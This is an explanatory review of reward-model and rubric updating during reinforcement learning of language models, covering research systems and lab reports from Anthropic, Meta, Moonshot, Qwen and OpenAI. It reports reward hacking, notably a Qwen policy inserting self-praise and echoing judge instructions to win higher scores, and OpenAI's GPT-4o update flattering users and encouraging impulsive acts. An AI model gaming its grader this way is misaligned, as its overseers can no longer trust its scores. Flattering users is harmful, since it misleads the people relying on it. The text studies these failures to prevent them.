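*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to the policy when the rubric writer has no outside reference. In the full method, the rubric writer earns reward for spreading out the answers' scores, covering varied topics, resembling an existing rubric for the question, and helping the policy revise its answers to score higher on that existing rubric. The version without a reference drops the resemblance reward and scores the revisions on the rubric writer's own rubric. The table gives results for a 4B policy trained on medical questions from HealthBench.

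| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
| Existing rubrics, fixed | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Moving rubrics without a reference | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Moving rubrics with a reference | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |

RaR-Medicine is another medical test, and FollowBench measures how often an answer obeys every constraint in its instructions. Without a reference, the changing rubrics produced a large gain on HealthBench, whose questions resemble the training ones, and losses on the other two tests, much as the fixed rubrics did. Only the version with a reference improved on all three. Changing the rubrics during training evidently doesn't stop a policy from learning habits that work only on questions like those it trained on. The same judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored answers in both training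 and evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gains may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

RACE takes its direction from the old rubric. For each saved pair of answers, a new rubric earns

reward = new gap / old gap, limited to the range from −1 to 1

where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's, and an old gap smaller than 0.05 counts as 0.05. Suppose the old rubric put a padded answer 0.05 ahead of a concise one. A new rubric that does the same earns the full reward of 1, while one that puts the concise answer 0.05 ahead earns −1. RACE can therefore preserve a distinction that the old rubric barely made, but it discourages the rubric writer from correcting a mistaken one.

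A wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily reflect quality, and it can even accompany more reward hacking. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the method from *DR Tulu*, which keeps the criteria with the widest spread, as a baseline on roleplay. The variance of scores within a group was 0.0137 for the baseline, about twice the 0.0063 for the paper's own system. Yet 9.6% of the baseline's outputs contained known reward-hacking patterns, compared with 5.3% for the paper's system and 6.1% before training.

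### When to change the rubric

The five systems all keep the judge's weights fixed, but they differ in what changes around it and when.

| System | What changes | When it changes | What else stays fixed | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Added criteria for each question | Every step | Initial criteria and the model that writes new ones | Research reports |
| EvoRubrics | Weights of the rubric writer | Every step | Existing rubrics used as a reference | Medical questions, conversation, following instructions |
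| DynamicRubric | Weights of the rubric writer | Between rounds of policy training | Ranked lists | Open-ended writing, mathematics, coding, a live search product |
| RACE | Weights shared by the policy and rubric writer | When scores saturate | Saved pairs and their old gaps | Eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge |
| EvoRS | Criteria, scoring methods and their combination | After a review every five steps, if a change passes a comparison | The current reward between reviews | Writing, roleplay and audits for hacking |

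DynamicRubric frames each round as a two-level problem. With θ for the policy's weights and φ for the rubric writer's, round t is

maximise J(θ, φₜ\*) over θ

where φₜ\* is the φ that maximises K(φ, θₜ₋₁)

J is the policy's average score, and K combines the separation and ranking rewards. In the two-level problem that Gauthier and colleagues described, the grader responded to the policy being trained. Here the rubric writer adapts to the previous policy and stays fixed while the new policy trains, so training again doesn't account for how the policy affects its next grader.

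RACE uses scores to decide when to switch between training the policy and training the rubric writer. The policy trains until a running average shows that about 40% of groups have high, nearly equal scores. The rubric writer then trains until its reward stops improving, and policy training resumes. A controller adjusts both thresholds, aiming for about 25 steps of policy training and 12 of rubric training per cycle.

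Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that scores saturate sooner as the policy improves. The controller could also explain part of the drop, because it shortens phases that exceed 25 steps. But it lengthens phases that fall below 25, so the further drop to 21.4 probably reflects faster saturation. The controller could also have overshot, since it reacts to the average length of past phases.

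The next table compares RACE's timing with alternatives. RewardBench2 tests whether a grader can pick out the better answers.

| Schedule | Policy's average on eight benchmarks | Rubrics' average on RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on saturation, targets of 25 and 12 steps | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Switching on saturation, targets of 10 and 5 steps | 71.4 | – |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
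| Fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 | 44.3 |

With shorter targets, the rubric changed more often and the whole advantage over fixed phases disappeared. The comparison doesn't show that the trigger caused the gain, because the fixed phases of 50 steps also differ from RACE's in length and give the rubric writer half the training steps instead of about a third. A fixed schedule of 25 and 12 steps would have isolated the trigger, but Chen and colleagues did not run one.

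EvoRS reviews its reward on a fixed schedule but may leave it unchanged. An AI agent reads recent outputs and a record of how each got its score, looks for a fault, and proposes several changes. Besides revising the criteria, EvoRS can add a penalty, a checklist or a rule for combining scores. If the policy invents statistics, for example, a new criterion about evidence may barely lower a score that reflects many qualities at once, whereas a separate penalty lowers it directly. When Li and colleagues allowed changes only to the criteria, performance on CoSER, a roleplay benchmark, fell from 65.7 to 61.2.

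Before changing the reward, EvoRS scores the same recent outputs with the current reward and with each proposal. It adopts a proposal only if the proposal corrects the faulty scores, leaves the scores of good outputs intact and still distinguishes between answers to the same prompt. This is a small judge audit inside the training loop that uses recent outputs instead of old anchors.

### Is it the movement or just a better rubric?

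A policy trained with a rubric that improves along the way might do just as well with the final rubric from the start. Li and colleagues tested this by training policies on the first reward system throughout, on the final one throughout, and on a reward that evolved from the first to the final. The research on switching judges doesn't include this comparison.

| Reward during training | WritingBench | CoSER |
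|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| First reward system throughout | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Final reward system throughout | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Evolving reward system | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The final system, used as a fixed reward, was hardly better than the first, so nearly all of EvoRS's advantage over the first system came from changing the reward during training. This is the most direct evidence that such changes can help, although the advantage on WritingBench is small.

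The experiment doesn't show why the final reward system did worse when it was fixed for the whole run. It may concentrate on faults that only a well-trained policy has, which would make it a poor reward early in training. Or perhaps a policy will exploit any reward that stays fixed for the whole run, and frequent changes interrupt this. Runs with weaker checks on new rewards provide some evidence for the second explanation. EvoRS scored 62.5 on CoSER when it didn't compare alternative changes and 63.9 when it couldn't reject an update, both above the fixed final system's 60.6. A reward from the middle of the run might also have worked better as a fixed reward than the final one.

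As a different control, Ding and colleagues froze the rubric writer's weights but let it produce rubrics as usual. The resulting policy did better than one trained on the existing rubrics and worse than one trained with the full method. On HealthBench, the full method scored 36.6%, while the ablated versions, including this one, scored between 29.1% and 34.5%. Updating the rubric writer therefore added between 2.1 and 7.5 points, based on a single run of each version.

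The ablation in *DR Tulu* compares the evolving rubric with the initial search-based criteria alone. Over 2,500 steps, training with the evolving rubric gave average scores up to 2 points higher across three benchmarks, and the gap widened during training. But the evolving rubric also contained more criteria, and Shao and colleagues did not train a policy on the final set from the start. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a more complete rubric rather than from changing it during training. Better static criteria also raised scores. After 500 steps, the average on four benchmarks was 56.7 with search-based criteria and 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory.

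The result may not carry over to other tasks. Li and colleagues tested the same method, as a competitor to their own, on writing and roleplay. It scored 56.2 and 59.6, slightly below the first reward system in the table above. There is less to look up for these tasks, so the new criteria were probably based on less outside evidence.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* compares an old rubric writer with an updated one in the second round of training. Both supervised the same policy, which had already trained once against the old rubric writer. The updated one produced larger gains on all four writing benchmarks, but it had also had an extra round of training, which might have helped even without newer answers from the policy. The paper trains a rubric writer for an extra round on the original policy's answers and finds that this can make it a worse evaluator. Using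 that rubric writer to train the policy would have been a fairer control, but the paper does not do this.

RACE has no control that isolates the effect of changing the rubrics during training. The closest is a policy trained on static rubrics from the original Qwen3-8B, which averaged 70.1 on the eight benchmarks. RACE averaged 70.8 without its filter for uninformative groups and 73.0 with it. Much of its advantage may therefore come from choosing which groups to train on. A run that combined the filter with static rubrics would test this, but Chen and colleagues did not report one.

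### Why reward curves can't be compared across rubric changes

All four later ankle answers scored 1.0 on the original rubric. Suppose the system replaces the criterion "rest the ankle" with "explain how to tell a sprain from a fracture". Only two of the four answers include this explanation, so the scores become 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, and the average falls to 0.9 although no answer has changed. Once the policy learns to include the explanation, the average returns to 1.0 and the system replaces another criterion.

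A chart of the reward would fluctuate between 0.9 and 1.0 while the answers steadily improved. A policy that forgot one skill whenever it learned another could produce the same chart. A rising reward is also ambiguous, because either better answers or easier new criteria can cause it.

A flat reward can be equally misleading. The method in *DR Tulu* keeps the added criteria whose scores vary most across reports, and a yes-or-no criterion varies most when half the reports meet it. As the policy improves, the system drops criteria that every report meets and adds ones that some reports fail. This keeps the average reward down even as the reports get better.

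With DynamicRubric, scores aren't strictly comparable even within one training step. The rubric writer writes a rubric for each group of answers after reading them, so the same answer could score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in another. This doesn't harm GRPO, but an average over many groups combines scores on different scales.

Reward curves can also mislead when researchers compare separate runs. Shao and colleagues found that training reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run, but the runs with the highest reward were not necessarily the best on benchmarks. They suspect that the training rubrics and judge don't match those of the benchmarks. Another possible cause is that the rubrics evolve differently in each run, which would put each run's reward on its own scale.

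A team can check whether the policy has improved by using both the old and new rubrics to score outputs saved before and after the change, as it would for a judge upgrade. It can also score every checkpoint with one fixed rubric that is never used in training. EvoRS already does part of this by scoring the same outputs with the current and proposed rewards.

### How strong is the evidence for stability?

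Ding and colleagues say that static rubrics give unstable rewards and that their own rubrics give stable ones. For the reasons above, a stable reward is weak evidence when the rubric writer changes at every step. Better evidence would come from repeated runs, long training, an independent measure of quality and a check on whether old faults return.

Repeated runs matter because many of the differences are small. RACE leads EvoLM by 1.7 points on average, though it leads on all eight benchmarks. Its scores come from three runs, but Chen and colleagues don't show how much the runs varied, and they took the baseline results from earlier reports. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the cost. Li and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judges, which makes the result less dependent on one judge's preferences but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

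Some of the experiments were also too short to rule out late failures. In the fixed-judge runs by Liu and colleagues, the sharp rise in gold scores that turned out to be hacking began only after 700 to 1,000 steps. RACE updated its policy 500 times, and EvoRubrics made one pass through 4,000 prompts. DynamicRubric's experiment on stale rubric writers covered two rounds, which is too few to reveal a cycle. The 2,500-step comparison in *DR Tulu* is more informative because the evolving rubric's advantage was still growing late in training.

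The independent evaluations are stronger. RACE's benchmarks mostly have known answers or software tests, so persuasive writing can't raise the scores much, but they don't measure the quality of open-ended text, which is what rubrics are mainly used for. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports gains in mathematics, science, coding and writing, and the writing gains remained when GPT-4.1 replaced the original evaluation judge. WeChat tested a model trained this way on its search users and found statistically significant increases in searches, time spent and positive user behaviour, though more time spent doesn't necessarily mean better answers. The company withheld the figures, and it compared the new model with the previous production model, so the test doesn't show whether a fixed rubric would have done as well.

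As with fixed judges, a high score on a grader benchmark does not replace these tests. In the RACE paper, Skywork-RM-V2 had the highest average on RewardBench2 (86.4, compared with 49.2 for RACE's rubrics), but the policy trained on it had the lowest average on the eight downstream benchmarks (63.5).

Li and colleagues come closest to measuring stability directly. They defined categories of reward hacking before comparing the methods, hid them from the agent that revises the reward, and applied them to outputs without knowing which method had produced each one. On writing tasks, hacking became more common during training with both fixed rubrics and rubrics whose criteria changed. With EvoRS, hacking stayed less common and fell further after a change to the reward. On roleplay tasks, they instead measured serious faults that the reward might overlook, and this measure fell after a repair at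 step 45. Because the audits use the same definitions throughout, their results can be compared across training, unlike rewards from a changing rubric.

Chen and colleagues found that scores were identical 24.2% of the time around step 50 and 22.4% around step 700, so saturation did not build up as it had with EvoLM. But the average standard deviation of scores within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064, which suggests that the rubrics were slowly becoming worse at separating answers even with regular updates.

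Neither measure fully tests for oscillation, in which the policy stops making a mistake, the rubric drops the criterion against it, and the mistake returns. The method in *DR Tulu* could in principle behave this way. Once no report contains Python code, every report gets the same score on the penalty for code, so the system deletes the penalty. If code reappears in some reports, GPT-4.1 can propose the penalty again at the next step, which should keep any relapse short. If code reappeared in every report at once, a new penalty would lower all the scores equally, and GRPO would learn nothing from it because it relies on differences between scores. To test for relapses, researchers would have to keep scoring new outputs on the deleted criteria, without using those scores as a reward.

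## What laboratories report about changing their graders

Most experiments on rewards that change during training use small policies, simulated labels or short runs. Companies have changed their graders at a much larger scale since at least 2022, and some have published how they did it. These reports can show that a procedure worked well enough to produce a usable model, but they rarely show that changing the grader was the reason it worked. That would take a second run with the old grader and everything else the same, and a company that already has a working model has little reason to pay for one.

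### Anthropic's weekly refresh

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. About once a week, the researchers gave the crowdworkers the latest policies to talk to, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those reward models.

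They did this because their reward models were least reliable on the highest-scoring answers. To measure the problem, they split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used only one as the reward. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the other. The original data contained few answers good enough to score that high, but a trained policy could supply more.

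Bai and colleagues then compared two policies trained with the same settings and equal amounts of data. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The second's learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: that same set, answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and the weekly refreshes. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues, who used simulated labels and much smaller models. However, each policy was trained only once, and only for helpfulness, and the two runs also used different prompts. The comparison doesn't show whether refreshing every week is better than every month.

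Anthropic trained a new policy in each round, so each policy trained against a single reward model from start to finish. The result is therefore good evidence for using fresh labels, but little evidence about whether a policy can train stably when its reward model is refreshed partway through.

The final reward model chose the preferred answer in 74% of held-out comparisons of early models' answers, but in only 67% of those from the weekly refreshes. The model had trained on both kinds of data, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean it had gone stale. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to better answers being harder to tell apart. A team that checks for staleness by measuring accuracy on new outputs has to allow for this effect.

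Fresh labels also can't fill a gap in the data if crowdworkers are still asked the question that caused it. For harmlessness, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two replies, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of how to handle a sensitive request well. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they proposed asking crowdworkers to pick the best reply in future.

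### Meta's successive reward models

Meta followed a similar routine for its open-weight chat models, described in *Llama 2* (2023). It collected human comparisons in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million in total, and trained five successive versions of the policy, V1 to V5, as its reward models improved. Meta says it collected fresh data because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the policy starts to write different answers, and it cites earlier research for this. The reward models also improved because they had more data each week, so their progress doesn't show how much the newer answers helped.

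The early versions used rejection sampling. The latest policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model picked one, and the next version was trained to imitate the chosen answers. Up to V3, those answers came only from the immediately preceding version. V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems and lost some other abilities.

Meta attributes the loss to the narrow source of the samples, not to the new reward model. If V2 rarely wrote good rhymes, V3 would have had few to imitate, even with a perfect grader. To address this, Meta added the top answers from all earlier versions. It reports a considerable improvement but gives no figures. It also doesn't say whether the latest reward model rescored the old answers, which matters because an answer that won under the first reward model might not win under the fourth.

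Meta also checked for reward hacking with a second, more general reward model trained on public datasets. The two models' scores had not diverged, and *Llama 2* suggests that the repeated updates may have helped. But the later versions also had a KL penalty, a limit of 200 to 400 PPO iterations, and early stopping on held-out prompts, any of which could have prevented hacking even with a fixed reward model. The second reward model also wasn't fully independent of Meta's own, which were trained on public preference data too.

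Two other checks were more independent. In each round of labelling, Meta included answers from both the previous policy and the new one, so the labels also showed whether people preferred the new version. Meta also used GPT-4 to judge its models against ChatGPT. The Llama models' lead was smaller than under Meta's own reward models, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. The lead could be smaller because the policy had partly learned the quirks of its own graders, but two judges can also disagree for other reasons.

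### Kimi K2's critic

By 2025, at least one developer was updating its grader during the training run. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with about one trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For creative writing and open-ended questions, a version of the model called the critic compares the policy's answers in pairs and ranks them. The critic uses a general rubric, a rubric meant to prevent reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular tasks.

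Moonshot first trained the critic on existing preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning with the policy's latest attempts at tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. For example, if the policy writes two confident solutions to an equation and the answer key shows that only one is right, an update could teach the critic to rank the correct solution higher. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgement on tasks that have no answer key.

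This goes further than *Cooper*, whose co-trained reward model graded only problems with known answers. It also adds an outside check that self-rewarding training lacks, since answer keys can correct the critic's mistakes in mathematics. A critic that learns to check steps instead of trusting a confident tone may also be harder to fool outside mathematics.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to writing. An answer key can't show whether a poem is moving, or whether a summary leaves out the most important point. If the policy discovers a trick that earns undeserved scores only on essays, updating the critic on mathematics may never correct the error. Those updates could even do harm, for example by teaching the critic to favour short stories laid out like mathematical solutions.

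The report claims improvements in creative writing and several other areas, but it includes no schedule of updates to the critic, no record of the critic's accuracy during training, and no run with a frozen critic. It also doesn't make clear whether the critic and the policy share weights. Kimi's launch post suggests that they do, because it describes the model as its own critic. If they do, every update to the policy would also change the grader, including updates that had nothing to do with judging.

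One design choice might make small changes in the critic less disruptive. Kimi K2's algorithm minimises the average of

[score − group mean − τ × log(new probability / old probability)]²

where τ controls how far the policy moves. As in GRPO, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Unlike GRPO, the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best answer is 0.3 above the mean. With three answers at 0.70 and one at 0.71, the best is only 0.0075 above it, so the push towards that answer is 40 times weaker. In GRPO, it would be slightly stronger.

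But this protection may not apply to the critic's verdicts, because a ranking puts one answer first and another last even when they are almost equally good. If Moonshot converts ranks directly into scores, a tiny change in the critic's judgments could still swap the top and bottom answers. The description of the critic doesn't cover how Moonshot turns ranks into scores.

### A fixed check beside the judge

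A laboratory can also use a fixed source of reward alongside a judge without changing the judge. The Qwen team did this for *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a pair of models that simulate computer environments by predicting what a real terminal, website or phone would return after an agent's command.

A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The average, multiplied by 5, gives a score between 5 and 25. Some tasks also come with a program that checks the prediction and returns either 0 or 25. The team combines the judge and the program in a ratio of 9 to 1 and describes the program as an "objective anchor" against reward hacking. (This anchor is a source of reward, whereas an anchor set only measures how a grader has changed.)

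If the ratio means a weighted average for each prediction, the anchor has fairly little influence. For example, a correct prediction might have an average rating of 4.0, while a wrong one might be persuasive enough to get 4.6 from the judge.

| Prediction | Judge's part (90%) | Program's part (10%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rated 4.0 | 18.0 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Wrong, rated 4.6 | 20.7 | 0 | 20.7 |

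The wrong prediction gets the higher reward. Passing the check adds as much reward as 0.56 rating points, so a trick that raises the rating by more than that still increases the total reward, even if the answer fails the check. On tasks without a checking program, nothing offsets the gain from the trick.

The policy did find a trick of this kind, inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions or repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Besides using the checking program, the team made the judge grade predictable content by exact match, so self-praise there earned nothing, and added a filter that removed the policy's reasoning before the judge read the prediction. The team reports that the final design trained stably, but it doesn't separate the effects of these fixes, so it is unclear how much the checking program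 contributed.

The team also tried rewarding predictions that a judge said could have come from a real environment, but training barely converged. When a prediction was nearly identical to the real output, the judge could not reliably tell them apart and often rejected good predictions. Bou and colleagues succeeded with a similar question by training the judge alongside the policy and using the judge's probability as the reward. The two projects differ in too many other ways to attribute that success to co-training, but the contrast suggests that the form of the verdict matters.

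*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows that training can collapse for reasons unrelated to the grader. When the team used several steps from the same recorded session as separate training examples, the examples shared long stretches of text and training quickly failed. Using one step per session fixed the problem. A team that had updated its judge in the same week might easily have blamed that update. The paper doesn't describe any update to the judge during training, so it isn't evidence about the effects of changing the grader.

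A fixed checking program would also be useful during a judge upgrade. Its pass rate on the same tasks can be compared before and after the switch, unlike the judge's average score. Teams would still need to audit the new judge before using it, because the program covers only some of the tasks and can't check some qualities.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known failure after a change of reward happened between releases rather than within a training run. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

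OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains each update on a weighted mix of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

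Changing the mix of graders can reverse a preference even if each grader's scores stay the same. Suppose the primary grader scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the grader based on user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on primary grader | Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
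| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The order flips when the weight on the primary grader drops below two thirds. A slightly larger addition might therefore do harm where a modest one would not, which could explain how several changes passed their separate tests and failed together. OpenAI did not publish its grader weights, or any runs that left out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs data was the main cause. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment.

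The episode is evidence of inconsistent behaviour across versions, since ChatGPT behaved noticeably differently from one week to the next for people who used it for personal advice. It doesn't show that co-training is unstable. OpenAI's account describes no grader that adapted to the policy, and no oscillation or collapse during training. The policy seems to have learned what the new mix rewarded.

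OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they share much of the bias of the reward that OpenAI had just added. Flattery that raised the reward would probably have raised the trial results too. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when both the judge that trained a policy and the gold judge wrongly gave its refusals high scores.

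The least formal check came closest to catching the problem. Some expert testers who talked to the model before release thought it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even where the evidence is qualitative. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers, more weight on hands-on testing, and better announcements of small updates. In its post from the first week, it said it was also revising how it uses feedback, to favour long-term satisfaction. Most of these measures change how OpenAI approves a model, which would help it catch a bad mix of rewards before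 release, but only the change to feedback addresses how the mix goes wrong in training.

Withdrawing the update took OpenAI about a day because it still had the earlier weights and so didn't have to train the habit out of the new model. A team can do this only if it saves the policy before each change of reward and notices the fault while the saved version is still good enough to use.

### Which failures become public

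OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the problem, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users and many of them could see it for themselves. When a training run collapses inside a company, outsiders don't see it. If ten teams tried updating a grader continuously, four abandoned it and the other six published reports on their finished models, readers would find six successes and no failures. Readers therefore can't estimate the failure rate from published reports.

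The failures that companies disclose tend to be ones they have solved. Meta described the lost rhymes along with the remedy, and the Qwen team listed the reward designs that didn't converge alongside the one that did. These details help anyone building a similar system, but they are weak evidence of how often such problems occur. Meta also found its problem by reading the model's output, so it would have missed a loss in an area that nobody read.
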